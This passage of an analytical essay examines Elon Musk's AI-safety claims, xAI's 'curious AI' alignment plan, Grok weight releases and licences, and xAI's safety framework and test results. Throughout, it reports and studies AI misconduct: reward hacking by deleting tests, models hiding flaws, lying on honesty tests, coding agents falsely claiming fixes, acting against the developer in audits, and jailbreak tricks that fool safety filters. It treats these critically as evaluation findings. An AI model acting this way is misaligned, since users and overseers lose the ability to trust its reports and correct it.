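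He may also have had less noble reasons. Pastis reports that two months before the launch, Musk called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The lawyer also got him to confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X are for-profit companies, and asked why he hadn't started a nonprofit. Musk answered that he thought he had, meaning OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

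The lawyer was paid to make Musk look bad, and the pattern he described doesn't show that Musk was insincere. Someone who honestly trusts himself more than he trusts Page or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would also worry more when one of them is in charge.

### When does building AI lower the risk?

Suppose a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20% likely if Musk stays out of AI. If building xAI would lower that to 18%, he should build it, because in a world of eight billion people that means 160 million fewer expected deaths. If competition from xAI would instead raise the risk to 22%, building it would mean 160 million more expected deaths. Musk would be right to call AI dangerous in both cases, so his warnings alone don't make him a hypocrite for building it.

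Which case is closer to the truth depends on how likely xAI is to build the first superintelligence, how safe that superintelligence would be, and how much xAI's presence makes everyone hurry. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Chance that xAI gets there first | Risk if xAI does | Risk if another company does | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (Musk stays out) | – | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 18% |
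| 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 20% | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| 20% | 14% | 24% | 22% |

If xAI has only a 10% chance of getting there first, its AI has to be perfectly safe to lower the total risk to 18%. If it has a 20% chance and its AI is twice as safe as its rivals', the result is the same, but only if competition doesn't lead anyone to cut corners. The last two rows account for cutting corners by adding two and four percentage points to everyone's risk, and two points are enough to cancel the whole benefit. But if Musk is right that competition makes companies honest, the risk from other companies might fall.

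To find out which row is most realistic, one would want to know:

- whether Grok does better than rival models when independent testers give them all the same safety tests
- whether other companies brought releases forward or shortened their testing because of xAI, which internal emails and sworn testimony would show better than public statements
- whether other companies adopted any safety method that xAI developed
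- how many of xAI's researchers would otherwise have worked for a rival. Musk hired several from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and someone who moves between companies adds less to the race than someone new to it.

Fridman asked Musk in late 2023 how he would keep xAI's work from becoming part of a race. Musk proposed an independent referee who could look into the leading companies and raise concerns publicly. A referee might make all of them safer, but that wouldn't settle whether the world is better off with xAI.

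Musk also had options besides building AI and staying out. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), quotes Rob Bensinger, who wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. If Musk could lower the risk to 15% by devoting his money and fame to such a ban, building xAI would be a mistake even if it lowered the risk to 18%. Musk thinks a pause is unrealistic, and he may be right. But he is one of the few people whose choices affect how realistic it is, and if every founder decides to build because the others will, their decisions together make a pause impossible.

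### An AI that finds people interesting

At the launch, Musk said he thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports him saying that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

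He preferred this to programming morality into an AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that teaching an AI to be good teaches it what the opposite is, so a small change could turn it bad. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander sympathises with the first reason but doesn't think the plan would work. He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might lose interest in people once it had learned what it wanted to know. He also doubts that the Waluigi effect is a big problem, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler and he had never seen this backfire.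 If goals do flip, he argues, curiosity could flip too, and the AI would prefer moon rocks to people.

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Developers can reward it whenever it seems curious, but several different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. For instance, it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because new people would complicate its picture of the world. Or it might be drawn to complexity, and random noise is more complex than people. Alexander says every AI company has this problem, not just xAI.

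Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If Musk builds curiosity into a superintelligence, he can't remove it later. But an obedient superintelligence would give its owner enormous power, which Musk said he feared a single dominant company would have. This is a real dilemma, and Alexander gives Musk credit for not wanting to be a dictator, but Musk would still be choosing the goal for everyone.

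He has sometimes stated the theory with great confidence. Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, quotes him saying that rigorous adherence to truth is "the only way" to build safe AI. He was more modest about the theory when he spoke with Patel.

### Would people end up like chimpanzees?

Musk told Patel that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists and is curious. He thought it would therefore want more intelligence in the universe and want to see where humanity goes. Patel thought understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans were three different goals. He said that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees expand.

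Musk replied that people could exterminate all chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. The comparison gives a reason to hope that humans would survive alongside AI, but not for much more, since chimpanzees have no say in the boundaries of their zones. People also protect chimpanzees because they feel sorry for them, not just because they are curious, and curiosity has led scientists to experiment on them.

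An AI that is only curious might not need many people either. A random survey of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point, however large the population is. If that precision were enough for the AI, it could keep only 10,000 people, or about one in every 800,000 alive today.

Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best humans could hope for. Musk expected a good future to look most like Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live alongside far more intelligent machines. He thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and said he would emphasise this to Grok, joking "that's your daddy". But if he has to tell Grok to look after people, he is programming morality into it, which his theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

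### Physicists who served bad regimes

Patel then asked how Musk would keep Grok truth-seeking as it gets smarter. Musk said Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct". He wanted it to start from axioms that are as close to true as possible and don't contradict each other, and to draw conclusions with the right probability. He also thought physics would keep Grok truth-seeking, because a rocket with a design error blows up.

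Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists had discovered new physics too. Musk said that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. He cited the German rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said ended up on death row for saying he wanted to go to the moon instead of making weapons. Patel asked, "But then he helped them, right?"

Musk's example of von Braun supports Patel's side. Whatever von Braun believed, he built rockets that hit London, and his grasp of physics made them more dangerous. If he did hide his disagreement with the people he worked for, he also resembles the AI that safety researchers worry about, which cooperates with its developers only as long as it has to.

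The underlying problem is that knowing facts doesn't determine what someone wants. A poisoner needs accurate chemistry as much as a doctor does. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the most common reason to be interested in truth is that it helps with some other goal.

Truth-seeking could still improve an AI's values somewhat. Some terrible goals depend on false beliefs, such as Nazi theories of race, and an AI that reasons carefully would reject those beliefs. Alexander hopes for something like this, noting that people who accepted slavery but otherwise had mostly good principles could eventually see the contradiction. But those people started with good principles, and an AI would need some too.

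### More interesting than rocks

When Patel asked why Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk said, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties". He thought it was better to try than not. He said an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than the rocks on Mars.

Patel replied that people may not be as interesting as whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a tiny number of extra, identical robots and lose everything it could have learned from humanity's future. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robots.

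Musk is right that an AI able to use the rest of the Sun's light would give up almost nothing by leaving people alone, since Earth receives less than a billionth of it. But unless the AI values people at least a little, it has no reason to make even that small sacrifice. An AI that hasn't yet spread beyond Earth would also have to give up much more to spare people, because it would compete with them for land and electricity.

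Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humanity only with dull alternatives, when an AI looking for the most interesting future would consider every alternative. He adds that if the AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to find is "nowhere". *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans aren't an efficient way to produce truths.

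Musk can fairly say that these are only probabilities, since nobody else has a guaranteed plan either. But his approach has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. His belief that humans won't control a far greater intelligence also makes the choice of values more important. Developers who can still switch an AI off may be able to correct its values later. If Musk is right, they will eventually lose that chance, and the AI's values will have to be good enough by then. Patel agreed that humans were very unlikely to keep 99% of the control, and thought that insisting on it would be "asking for a coup".

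### The lesson of HAL

Musk also told Patel that he thinks an AI could "go insane and do terrible things" if developers make it say things it doesn't believe or give it incompatible axioms. In 2023, he had similarly called it very dangerous to teach an AI to lie.

Musk used HAL, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that people shouldn't make an AI lie. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning what it was, so it concluded that it had to take them there dead. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. LeCun discussed the same film in 2019 and concluded that HAL needed constraints. All three readings fit the plot, but a film's plot isn't evidence about real AI.

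Musk's worry still has some merit. If developers reward a model for statements it has good reason to think are false, they train it to deceive and make it harder to supervise. But a safeguard doesn't have to involve lying. For example, a model can refuse to explain how to grow smallpox without saying anything false.

### Is reality the best verifier?

Patel replied that most of a model's training has little to do with politics. In reinforcement learning, a verifier, such as a program that tests the model's code, checks whether the model has solved a problem and earned its reward. Sometimes the model can get the reward without solving the problem, for instance by deleting the test, which is called reward hacking. Patel said people can catch it for now, but he worried about models that do work people can't check, such as designing SpaceX's next engine.

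Musk said that "reality is the best verifier". He expects that developers will test an AI's designs and theories against the physical world, and he called physics "the one thing you can't fool".

This answer works well if the AI only pretends to have designed a working engine, but less well if the engine has a rare flaw. An engine that explodes once in every 1,000 firings has a 98% chance of surviving 20 test firings, and engineers would need about 3,000 firings to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. An AI that knows about the flaw and keeps quiet will therefore usually get its reward. If it mentions the flaw, the engineers may reject the design, so the training could teach it to keep quiet.

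Patel objected more generally that an AI can get the physics right and still lie to people about what it did. Musk said only that an AI must at least know what is physically real, and that this was "a very big deal". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show why knowing what is real isn't enough. They had to be right about how the company's computers worked, and training that used reality as the verifier would have rewarded them for getting in.

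Musk also pointed out that humans fool other humans all the time. But people have some chance of catching a liar about as clever as they are, and Musk expects AI to be vastly more intelligent than its human supervisors.

### A debugger for the mind

When Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk said developers need very good ways to look inside the mind of an AI. He said xAI was working on this and that Anthropic had done a good job of it. He wants a debugger that can trace a mistake or an attempt at deception to single neurons if necessary, and show whether it came from the original training data or a later stage of training. Programmers can already step through ordinary code to find an error such as one equals sign where there should be two. Musk thought debugging an AI was harder but solvable.

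This is the best part of his plan, because a debugger might reveal a lie even when the engine works. It doesn't depend on his theory about truth-seeking, though, and would be just as useful for an AI that follows orders. A debugger for AI is harder to build than the comparison suggests, because nobody wrote a model's weights or knows what each one is supposed to do.

Mowshowitz suspects that Musk wants to train models on what such a debugger finds inside them, which Mowshowitz calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers penalise a model whenever the debugger detects deception, the model may become honest or may learn to deceive in ways the debugger misses, and the debugger's output would be the same in both cases.

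Patel asked Musk what he was waiting for before making this research a hundred times bigger. Musk began to say that xAI had "several hundred people who…", then explained at length why he prefers to call them engineers rather than researchers. He did not say how many were working on the debugger.

xAI could test part of his theory without waiting for a superintelligence. It could take two copies of the same model, give one of them extra training that rewards accurate predictions about physical experiments, and then give both the opportunity to earn a reward by deceiving a user. If the more accurate copy deceived people less often, that would be some evidence that truth-seeking in science carries over to honesty with people. If both copies lied equally often, Musk would need a separate way to make Grok honest.

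## Did xAI publish its model weights as Musk said it would?

xAI has published the weights of two Grok models. It released Grok-1's in March 2024, in the week Musk had announced, and Grok 2's in August 2025, about a year after that model's launch. Musk then said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but xAI still hadn't published it by late November 2026, about nine months after it was due. When he announced these plans, he gave no safety reason for publishing a model or for waiting.

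### "Six months even"

In November 2023, days after xAI showed the first Grok to selected users, Fridman asked Musk about the pros and cons of open-sourcing AI and wondered whether it could stop one company from getting far ahead in AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Musk first said that really deep intelligence needs a lot of computing power, so nobody can run AGI on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet".

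Fridman asked again, and Musk said he was "generally in favor of open sourcing", perhaps with "a slight time delay, I don't know, six months even". He didn't say what the delay was for, when the six months would start, or whether they would apply to every Grok. His "even" suggests he thought six months was fairly long. If he meant that xAI would usually publish a model within about six months of its launch, we can compare that with xAI's releases, though Musk could fairly say he never committed to it.

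Musk was less forgiving of OpenAI in the same conversation. He said the "open" in its name was supposed to mean open source, and that turning it into a closed company "for maximum profit" was "not good karma". In 2024, he made four legal filings accusing OpenAI of abandoning its open-source roots, by Futurism's count. At the Qatar Economic Forum in May 2025, he attacked it again for being closed source, according to Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5*. At that point, xAI had published the weights of only one model, Grok-1.

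### How long did each Grok take?

On 3 November 2023, Musk announced that xAI would release its first AI to a select group the next day (Fortune, 2023). On 11 March 2024, he wrote that Grok would go open source within a week, and xAI published the weights on 17 March. That was 134 days after the announced release date and almost seven weeks before a six-month delay would have ended.

xAI took much longer to release Grok 2's weights. In August 2025, Musk said that xAI would open-source the model, and the company did so later that month. He called it "our best model last year" in his announcement, which Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes. Musk used the name Grok 2.5, while The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* identifies the weights on Hugging Face as Grok 2. The lag is about 12 months from the launch of Grok 2. If he meant a later version,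 the lag would be shorter but still nearly eight months at least, because Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that xAI trained and used the model in 2024.

The table gives the main generations and the latest versions of Grok 4. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, but the models are still called Grok. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) and *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cover two recent launches.

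| Model | Launch | When Musk said the weights would come out | When they came out | Release lag in months | Licence for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-1 | 4 November 2023 | By 18 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | 4.4 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | Announced earlier in August 2025 | Late August 2025 | About 12 | xAI's own community licence |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About February 2026 | Not by late November 2026 | 21 so far | None |
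| Grok 4 | July 2025 | – | Not by late November 2026 | 16 so far | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | – | Not by late November 2026 | 4.5 so far | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | – | Not by late November 2026 | 3.5 so far | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | – | Not by late November 2026 | 2 so far | None |

xAI published only Grok-1's weights within six months of launch. By that standard, Grok 2's weights were about six months late, Grok 3's are 15 months overdue and Grok 4's are 10 months overdue, while those of the three most recent versions aren't due yet. Meta has been faster, even since it began keeping its best models closed. It published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 between 66 and 98 days after launch.

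TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes a different rule, in which xAI publishes an older generation once newer versions are stable. It gives Grok-1 as an example, but xAI published Grok-1 about five months before it launched Grok 2. The rule fits Grok 2 better, since Grok 3 and Grok 4 were already out when xAI published Grok 2. Under this rule, xAI also wouldn't have to publish Grok 4 yet, because there is no Grok 5.

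But under this rule xAI largely decides when a model is due for publication, because it chooses the version numbers. It launched Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within 11 weeks in 2026. If it had called one of them Grok 5, Grok 4 would have been next in line.

### What happened to Grok 3?

Musk's promise about Grok 3 is the easiest to test because he named the model, the action and an approximate date, and attached no conditions. In the same August 2025 post that announced the Grok 2 release, he wrote, "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months." Grok 4 had come out the month before, so xAI did not need to wait for a successor to Grok 3.

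On 8 February 2026, about two weeks before the six months were up, someone on X asked Musk whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he replied "Yes". Only publishing the weights could fulfill his pledge, although TechBriefly writes that this reply "fulfills" it. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that the release would come soon. In late July, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, noted that people were still waiting. The summary is a weak source on its own, but in late November xAI's public repositories still held the weights of only Grok-1 and Grok 2.

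The verdict on the date is therefore "contradicted", because "about six months" could mean seven or eight months, but hardly 15. The February reply gave no date, so xAI can still do what it promised. If it eventually publishes Grok 3, Musk will have kept his promise late.

Musk admits to being far too optimistic about schedules, and that may be the only reason he missed this date. But most of his missed dates involve things his companies still have to invent. Grok 3 was already finished and in use when he made the promise. To publish its weights, xAI would have to choose a licence, prepare the files and write instructions for running them, as it had just done for Grok 2.

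Neglect is another possible explanation. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Musk renamed the engineers' chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August 2026. He reportedly showed engineers data on how far they trailed their rivals, asked them to justify their use of processors and cared more about revenue per processor than about test scores. A company with these priorities could easily keep putting off a release that earns nothing.

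The same report weakens the argument that xAI kept Grok 3 closed to protect its revenue. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power. Giving away a model from early 2025 wouldn't endanger that income, and few customers would pay for Grok 3 when they could have Grok 4.7. xAI might still want to hide technical details used in its newer models, but Musk hasn't said so.

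### What do the licences allow?

xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, the standard open-source licence that Meta later used for Muse Glimmer. Anyone may run the model, change it, sell a product based on it or use it to help train another model.

The Grok 2 licence is much narrower. A university researcher can use the model for free. The Decoder reports that a business has to follow xAI's guidelines, but Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* calls the licence non-commercial. Anyone who passes the model on must include the words "Powered by xAI".

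Grok 2's licence is most restrictive for xAI's rivals. Briefly's *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* quotes a clause that forbids using the model, its derivatives or its output to train or improve other models. For example, a start-up that trained its own small language model on 10,000 sample answers from Grok 2 would break the licence, though it could have done the same with Grok-1 under Apache 2.0. An AI engineer quoted in Deccan Chronicle described the licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms". Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is more generous here, since it lets developers distil the model into smaller ones.

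Tech Newsday adds that xAI can revoke the Grok 2 licence. A company that had built its customer service on Grok 2 would then have to replace the model.

Musk called Grok 2 "open source", as Zuckerberg did with Llama, and both were wrong in the strict sense of the term. But Musk had sued OpenAI over how open it was, so it is reasonable to hold him to a stricter standard. OpenAI also published the weights of its new gpt-oss models that same August, while the model xAI published was from the year before.

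### What is an old model still good for?

By the time xAI published Grok 2's weights, several Chinese companies had published better models. Beebom names Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leaders. A developer who only wanted a capable free model had little reason to choose Grok 2.

Running the model also takes expensive hardware. The download is 42 files totaling about 500 gigabytes, and Techzine reports that users need eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. That minimum provides only 320 gigabytes, so the weights have to be stored less precisely to fit. At one byte per parameter, the model's 268 billion parameters take up 268 gigabytes. Many universities and companies can afford to buy or rent the machines.

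Researchers can still learn a lot from an old model. They can test how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals, or look for the parts of the network that make it favour one political view. They can also compare Grok-1 with Grok 2 to see how xAI's methods changed. But the model's age matters a great deal if they want to know whether the Grok that people are using this week is biased or unsafe.

In July 2026, xAI published the code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, which let outsiders check a current xAI product. Security researchers had found that earlier versions copied users' entire projects, including private data, to the company's servers without clear consent. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) reports that Musk promised to delete all of the copied data. Willison (2026) found remnants of the upload function in the published code, though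 it seemed to be disabled. Users could act on that finding because it concerned the tool they had at the time. But xAI did not publish the weights of Grok 4.5, the model behind the tool.

Rivals learn little from the weights about how xAI chose its training data, which Musk considers the harder part. "What do you do with that giant file of numbers?" he asked Fridman. He said that there are few lines of code and that most of the software work goes into separating good data from bad.

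Publishing an old model also does little to address the problem Fridman had raised, that a single company could get far ahead of the others on AGI. Suppose the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every six months, and that xAI keeps up with the best. A six-month-old model could then handle tasks half as long as xAI's newest model can, a 12-month-old model a quarter as long, and a 21-month-old model about one eleventh as long. The doubling time is hypothetical, but with any steady progress, a delay that seems short can leave the public with much less capable models.

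### Did risk decide any of this?

Musk didn't justify a delay as a head start for defenders, either to Fridman or in August 2025. Outlook Business reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* that experts were pointing at the time to Grok's recent safety lapses, including hateful and conspiratorial answers. In his announcement, Musk said only that Grok 2.5 had been xAI's best model and that Grok 3 would be next.

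This is odd for someone who, two months after Grok 2's launch, gave 10% to 20% odds of AI going bad. Those odds are about AI as a whole, so they don't imply that publishing Grok 2 was dangerous. But they are a reason to check whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights, because nobody can take the weights back. A fixed six-month delay can't replace that check, because it is the same for dangerous and harmless models.

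His remark about basement PCs doesn't help much here, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to train the model. He told Fridman that xAI had trained Grok on 8,000 processors, which few attackers could afford, but eight are enough to run Grok 2.

Musk has a good reply. When xAI published Grok 2, anyone who wanted to misuse an open model could already download a better one, so the release probably added almost no danger. Grok-1 wasn't at the frontier either, since xAI's own write-up compared it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Withholding Grok 3 can't have helped anyone build a weapon. Musk fears a future superintelligence, especially one that a single careless company controls, and he can say that publishing weights works against that.

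The two halves of this reply conflict. Grok 2 was safe to publish because everyone already had something better, and for the same reason publishing it took no power away from the leading companies. To take power from them, xAI would have to publish a model close to the best in the world, and then it could no longer assume that the release adds no danger. Musk would need to decide in advance which test results would make him keep the weights private. Zuckerberg, who sounded much less worried about AI, at least gave Patel a vague condition of this kind.

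## Did xAI's safety work match its founder's warnings?

xAI's safety work mostly did not match its founder's warnings. The company tests its models and publishes results, and for about ten months it had two numerical limits that a model had to meet before release. But it launched Grok 4 six weeks before it published a safety report on the model, broke one of its limits within a week of announcing it, and later removed both numbers. Its most thorough report, on Grok 4.20 in April 2026, was a real improvement, although it showed that Grok had become much easier to hijack.

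Musk's odds of 10% to 20% make caution very valuable, even if no particular Grok was about to cause a disaster. If a precaution lowered the chance of human extinction by just a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which is worth far more than a few weeks of sales. One would expect a developer who believed this to:

- test each model for dangerous abilities before launch
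- announce in advance which results would stop a release
- employ enough people to do this work, and give one of them the power to say no
- delay a model that fails.

Musk could answer that a delay might let a less careful company get ahead, but xAI has to do its safety work well to be the more careful company.

### A draft with placeholder numbers

xAI had promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). xAI (2025) produced a draft on 10 February 2025, in time for the next summit in France, and said it would release an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft didn't cover its next big release.

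The draft listed tests but didn't set limits. In a copy from 20 February, xAI (2025) wrote "X%" as a placeholder next to each test, followed by an example of a possible limit. One example was a score below 15% on a test of practical virology, where expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Another was lying in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty. xAI also considered limits on how much Grok values power, favors spreading AIs similar to itself and resists changes to its values. These tendencies are close to the dangers Musk talks about.

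The three months passed without an update. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (TechCrunch, 13 May 2025) reports criticism from the watchdog group the Midas Project that the draft also failed to explain how xAI would identify and reduce risks.

### Two limits

xAI published its final *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025, more than three months late. The framework covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and sets one numerical limit for each (xAI, 2025).

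For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with SecureBio and other organisations to identify five steps at which an attacker would need help: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the theory and carrying out the methods. If someone asked Grok why the smallpox sample in Patel's example didn't grow, the safeguards would work roughly like this:

1. A filter checks whether the conversation touches on one of these steps, such as producing a pathogen on the American government's list of dangerous agents.
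2. If it does, the filter blocks the answer and the user gets a brief refusal.
3. If the filter misses the question, Grok may still refuse. xAI has trained it to decline requests that show a clear intent to commit serious crimes, and repeats this rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation.

Before releasing a model, xAI has to show that the model answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal test. Limiting answers makes more sense than limiting test scores, as the draft did, because a model that scores high on a biology exam isn't dangerous if it won't answer an attacker's questions. But one in 20 is a lenient limit. If each rephrasing of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

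The limit is also useless for open weights because it measures safeguards that a downloader can remove. xAI set no level of ability at which a model would be too dangerous to publish, whereas Meta rates a model's danger before it adds safeguards. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 that same month. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), released the same day as the framework, says that previous generations of Grok had been willing to "facilitate serious criminal activity". Anyone can now run Grok 2 without xAI's filters, though better open models already existed.

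To assess the risk of loss of control, xAI used MASK, a test with 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, such as speaking for a company with a faulty product, and finds out in a separate conversation what the model believes. The model's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief under pressure. xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate below 50%.

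That is a lax standard for a company whose founder wants a truth-seeking AI and has called it very dangerous to teach an AI to lie. It is laxer than it looks, because the rate is measured over all questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief and so cannot lie. A model that has consistent beliefs about 80% of the questions and lies on 49% of all questions is lying in about 61% of the cases where it could.

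MASK also tests whether a model is so obedient that it lies when its user wants it to, which is different from the danger Musk fears, an AI that deceives its developers for reasons of its own. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, criticises xAI for using the test at all. AI Lab Watch, which reposted the piece a week later, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment" and notes that xAI hadn't replied.

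### Over the limit within six days

On 26 August 2025, six days after setting the limit, xAI reported that its new programming model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, but it still released the model.

| Model | Date of the report | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
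| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives a reason for the release. xAI didn't expect people to use the model much as a general assistant, so it saw no serious concern. It also considered the model low-risk because it knew less about weapons and hacking than Grok 4. The second point is fair, since a weaker model can do less harm. But as the LessWrong post points out, xAI hadn't limited its rule to certain uses or abilities.

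The first point is weaker because honesty matters a lot in programming. A programmer who lets an AI change hundreds of files relies on it to report truthfully whether it ran the tests. xAI evidently came to agree, since its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) includes an internal test of whether a coding model claims edits or fixes it never made. Grok 4.5 scored 84% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65%, with a higher score meaning fewer false claims.

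The framework did acknowledge that a model's benefits could outweigh the risks identified by a particular test. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that xAI would give to trusted defenders. But xAI didn't make this argument for Grok Code Fast 1, and didn't mention that the model had exceeded the limit.

xAI was no more open about the limit a month later. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the 63% rate without reasoning only as a noticeable increase over the rate with reasoning. xAI had found that a few lines in the system prompt, telling the model to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user, lowered the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. It left those lines out of the released version and recommended that developers add them if truthfulness was particularly important to them. Yet its framework said that xAI directly instructs its models not to deceive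 users. The model card is inconsistent on this, since it also states that xAI had added such an instruction.

Grok 4.1 narrowly met the limit. On a 1,000-question test, a model with a true lying rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 49% or lower about a quarter of the time by chance.

### Did xAI test Grok 4 before launching it?

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported eight days later that the company had released it without a safety report, and explained why the timing of tests matters: if a developer finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it may need to add safeguards. xAI's report followed on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It was the company's first.

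xAI found that Grok 4's expert-level biology was the area of highest concern. On text questions from the virology test, which is about fixing problems in the laboratory, the version for developers got 60% and the one in the Grok app got 71%. Human experts averaged 22.1%. Answering written questions is still easier than growing a virus, though.

xAI responded with filters for biological and chemical weapons, and concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk overall. With its safeguards, the model refused nearly all of the harmful requests in xAI's own test. But xAI tested the versions that were available in August, including a system prompt with additional safeguards. These results don't establish how safe Grok 4 was when people started using it on 9 July. xAI may have run similar tests before the launch, but it gave outsiders no way to know.

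Microsoft ran its own tests of Grok 4, which it offers to its cloud customers. Its product page, *Grok 4*, warns that the model is less aligned than the other models Microsoft evaluated and sells directly. Microsoft found higher risks of harmful content and lower scores on tests of safety and jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around a model's refusals. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, one of xAI's rivals, but it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a model it was trying to sell.

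xAI later found a mistake in its tests. It had described its set of harmful requests as covering six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that the results in earlier reports came only from the English requests. When xAI tested Grok 4.1 in all six languages, the model answered 5% to 7% of them, whereas the earlier reports had given rates of about zero. xAI deserves credit for admitting this, but for three months its published results had made Grok look safer in other languages than anyone had shown it to be.

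The same report contains the best evidence on the limit for biological and chemical questions. xAI's filter missed 3% of the restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When the questions included a trick designed to fool the filter, it missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. The framework didn't specify whether the limit of one in 20 applies to such attacks. Grok itself might still refuse what the filter misses. If it refused nine out of ten of those questions, users who tried the trick would get answers to only 2% of the biology questions, but a trick that fools the filter may well fool Grok too.

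### Grok 4.20 and its successors

xAI's fullest safety report is the one on Grok 4.20. For the first time, xAI described giving an early version to outside testers, some of whom looked for deception and scheming, though it didn't publish their findings. It also ran an automated audit, in which another AI system invents situations that might tempt Grok to misbehave.

| How often the model… | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
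| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| changes its answer to suit the user | 7% | 19% | 4% |
| acts against xAI in the audit | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| carries out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud | 14% | 14% | 30% |
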